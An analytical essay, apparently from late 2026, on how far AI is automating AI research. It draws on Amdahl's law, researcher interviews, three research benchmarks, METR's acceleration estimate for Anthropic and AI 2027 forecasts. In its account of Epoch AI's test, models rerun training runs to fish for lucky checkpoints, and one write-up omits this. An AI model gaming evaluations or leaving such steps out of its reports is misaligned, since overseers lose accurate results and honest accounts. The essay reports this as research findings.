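A warning that a serious cyberattack may be two years away is based on a certain pace of AI progress. If AI systems did most AI research, two years of progress might take one, and there would be less time to prepare for every other danger too. The small group in the earlier example needed about 2.3 to 5.7 years to put a dangerous capability to use. If the AI system became cheaper and more reliable twice as fast, but the group's preparations took as long as before, that range would fall to about 1.3 to 3.6 years.

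In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use "adaptation lag" to describe one result of automating AI research, in which safety measures and governments fall behind fast-changing capabilities. They propose two thresholds. A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. AI agents reach the second when they can improve to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with limited computing power and help from only a handful of people. A company could reach the first without its agents reaching the second, because mostly automated research may still be slow.

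### How much one faster step helps

AI research involves choosing a question, designing experiments, writing code, running it on scarce computing power and judging the results. AI may speed up some of these much more than others. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the consequence in 1967, for computers that could speed up only part of a program. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

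overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold makes the whole 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. The whole can never go more than 5 times as fast, however fast that part becomes, because the other 20% takes as long as before.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, divided as in the first column of this invented example:

| Days spent on | Without AI | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding 100 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast and half the experiments |
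|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Designing experiments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing code | 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Running experiments | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Judging results | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Overall speedup | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The first coding system saves 36 days. A system ten times faster still would be a more striking demonstration but would save fewer than four more days. By then, experiments take up over half of the project's time, so an AI system that could reach the same answer with half as many experiments would help far more. To judge a coding result, we therefore need to know how much of the remaining time goes into coding.

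The formula treats research as a fixed list of steps done one after another. If steps overlap, speeding up one that is off the critical path saves no time. AI can also add work. If people needed ten days to check the code and results, the first gain in the table would shrink from 1.6 times to 1.4.

Reorganizing the work can also produce more than the formula allows. A laboratory that can write code quickly can try an idea in many small experiments before running a large one, or rewrite its training software to get more out of each chip, which also speeds up the experiments. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers tend to take on bigger problems rather than finish the old ones sooner. If a laboratory kept spending 80% of its time on the accelerated work and did ten times as much of it, its total work would increase by a factor of 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2. Its progress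 would increase by the same factor only if the extra work was as useful as the original work.

### What AI researchers said would change their minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject.

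Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

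Some of the milestones they suggested are specific enough to check. One participant's milestone was AI that could do software tasks that take a person 40 hours, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This participant guessed that it would take another five doublings at four months each, which would have meant spring 2027. But METR (2026) reported in June that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its choices of method. An AI system that trained a 7-billion-parameter model almost unaided would have impressed another participant. The Decoder reported that Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. This meets only part of the milestone, because post-training is the later stage of training.

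| Milestone suggested in 2025 | Late 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Success in mathematics competitions | Met | Olympiad gold, then proofs of open problems |
| 10,000 lines of correct code | Probably met | Very large software projects, when results are easy to check |
| Software tasks that take a person 40 hours | Probably met | The same projects, though METR's measure has become unreliable |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model almost unaided | Partly met | Sol's post-training of Luna |
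| Companies keep their most advanced models internal | Partly met | Internal models proved major theorems, and Anthropic paused new releases |
| Researchers become ten times as productive | Not shown | Measured gains in the pace of research are much smaller |
| AI invents a new post-training method that works on a large model | Not met | Agents fell far short in an October test |

AI has done best on the milestones about code and competitions, as many participants expected. The milestone about internal models shows that an indicator can be reached for a reason other than the one it was meant to detect. The forecaster who suggested it thought secrecy would signal very rapid progress, but Anthropic said it paused its releases to let safety measures catch up.

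The post-training result also looked less impressive by OpenAI's own standard. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. An interviewee had anticipated this kind of mismatch, arguing that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger that motivated it.

### Three tests of AI as a researcher

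Three tests in 2026 went beyond coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results.

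| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Raise the score on eight set problems | Invent a better training method | Write a paper that answers a set question |
| Resources | 40 hours on one AI chip | 3,000 chip-hours per model | Six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips |
| Standard | Best of at least two experts on each problem | The method in a recent human paper | Acceptance at a top AI conference |
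| Best result | Same score as the expert with 1/2.3 of the computing | 15% of the human method's gain | 2 out of 6, a rejection |

In TasteVal, the model being tested describes an experiment but writes no code. A separate coding agent runs the experiment and reports back, and the model then designs the next one. The experts it is compared with use the same coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results still doubles about every 15 months.

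Epoch AI tested whether models could match the gain from a human-developed technique in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Newer models that had probably seen the paper on the technique in training still failed to match its results, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only problem.

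The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 colleagues who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept recommending rejection, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

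The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. They disclosed this, published most of the evidence, and saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why the tests disagree

The best model in TasteVal was newer than any that Kirgis and colleagues used, but that explains only part of the difference. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, statistically indistinguishable from the best experts, yet reviewers firmly rejected two papers it wrote. It could choose a sensible next experiment when given the problem and a reliable score, but it couldn't tell when its evidence was good enough to answer an open question.

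Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score mattered by withholding it on four problems. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had also worked with the score, so they might have done worse without it too. Still, a drop of this size would help explain the failures in the other two tests.

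TasteVal also didn't require much invention, and neither people nor models are likely to invent much in 40 chip-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the AI solutions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't have one either. About 72% of them combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed part of one.

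Epoch AI, by contrast, compared the models it tested with a human success. Other researchers had presumably tried to improve training and failed, but benchmarks aren't based on failed attempts. Both Epoch AI's results and those of Kirgis and colleagues show that AI is well below the best human work. Neither group had people attempt the same task with the same resources, so the results don't show how AI compares with a typical researcher. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research, which may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

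The three tests are more consistent on judging results, which the AI systems did poorly in each. In TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The models in Epoch AI's test exploited the same kind of chance variation, and the agents in the third test drew broad conclusions from small samples. Judging results is therefore a better candidate for the binding constraint than coding is. Choosing which questions to study could be another candidate, but the tests didn't measure it because all three supplied the question.

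### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during that year. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress a lot. They mean AI that a company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028.

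This was a large change. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The group had also changed its milestones during the year. In April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their dates for the automation of coding, partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, now thought automating it would require AI to handle tasks that take a person one year rather than three. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any particular task length would show that AI could replace programmers,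 and preferred to measure how much AI speeds programmers up.

The main reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

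Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

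Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Eighty percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same figure. In August, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. Amdahl's formula shows why they took the speedup so seriously. If human work and waiting for experiments each took half the time, the human work would have to go 5.7 times as fast to speed up the whole by a factor of 1.7.

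But a result this surprising may also mean the measurement was wrong. METR said a true figure of 1.3 would not surprise it, and 80% of that increase would leave AI's contribution at only 1.24 times. The group's methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028, but many of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement adds less support than it would if they were independent.

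### Computing power and research judgment

The objection about computing power is that AI systems can write experiments much faster than a company can run them. TasteVal suggests that choosing better experiments would ease this problem. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. However, TasteVal's problems needed only one chip, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. Skill at choosing such small experiments may not help as much with large training runs, where each mistake costs far more and a method that worked on a small model can fail.

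Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what would happen if their results did carry over. In one of the AI Futures Project's models, the chance that better experiment choice alone would make progress feed on itself rose from 51% to 88%, though they call this a naive extrapolation. In a second model, progress could sustain itself under most assumptions if AI did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Even a real early speedup therefore doesn't show that runaway progress has begun.

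The objection about judgment is that METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, where AI is strongest. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of research. But those few decisions may delay the rest of the work. If they took 30% of the time, automating everything else could make research at most 3.3 times as fast.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they tested may not be necessary for faster AI progress. Companies might make much of that progress by combining and tuning existing methods, as TasteVal's human experts did. There is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence that AI will soon make the researchers unnecessary is much weaker, because it depends on abilities that models have so far shown only on problems set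 for them.

### A test that would separate the two views

The two sides disagree about whether AI can make advances when nobody has given it a score to improve or shown it which approach to take. Another coding record wouldn't settle this, because both sides already agree that AI codes well.

A better test would use 20 research problems that people had recently solved but not yet published. AI agents and human teams who didn't know the solutions would get the same amount of time and computing power, with no scoring program. Other researchers would then rerun each method on a much larger model and measure the gain, without knowing who had produced it. In a second round, the AI agents would get ten times the computing power, to show whether computing power or judgment had limited them.

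If AI is as good as the human teams, it should win about ten of the 20 problems. If judgment is still a serious obstacle, it might win about two. A reasonable milestone would be at least six wins. If the problems are independent, AI would reach that milestone about 98% of the time in the first case and about 1% in the second, a likelihood ratio of nearly 90. Giving each side 3,000 chip-hours per problem would cost about $300,000 for the first round, at the $2.50 per chip-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used. That excludes salaries, model use and the large reruns.

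The organizers would have to start soon, since a year-long test might finish after the event it was meant to predict. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If the 2027 forecast is right, companies can't wait for the test result to start securing their models against theft and learning to detect agents that misuse their computing power.
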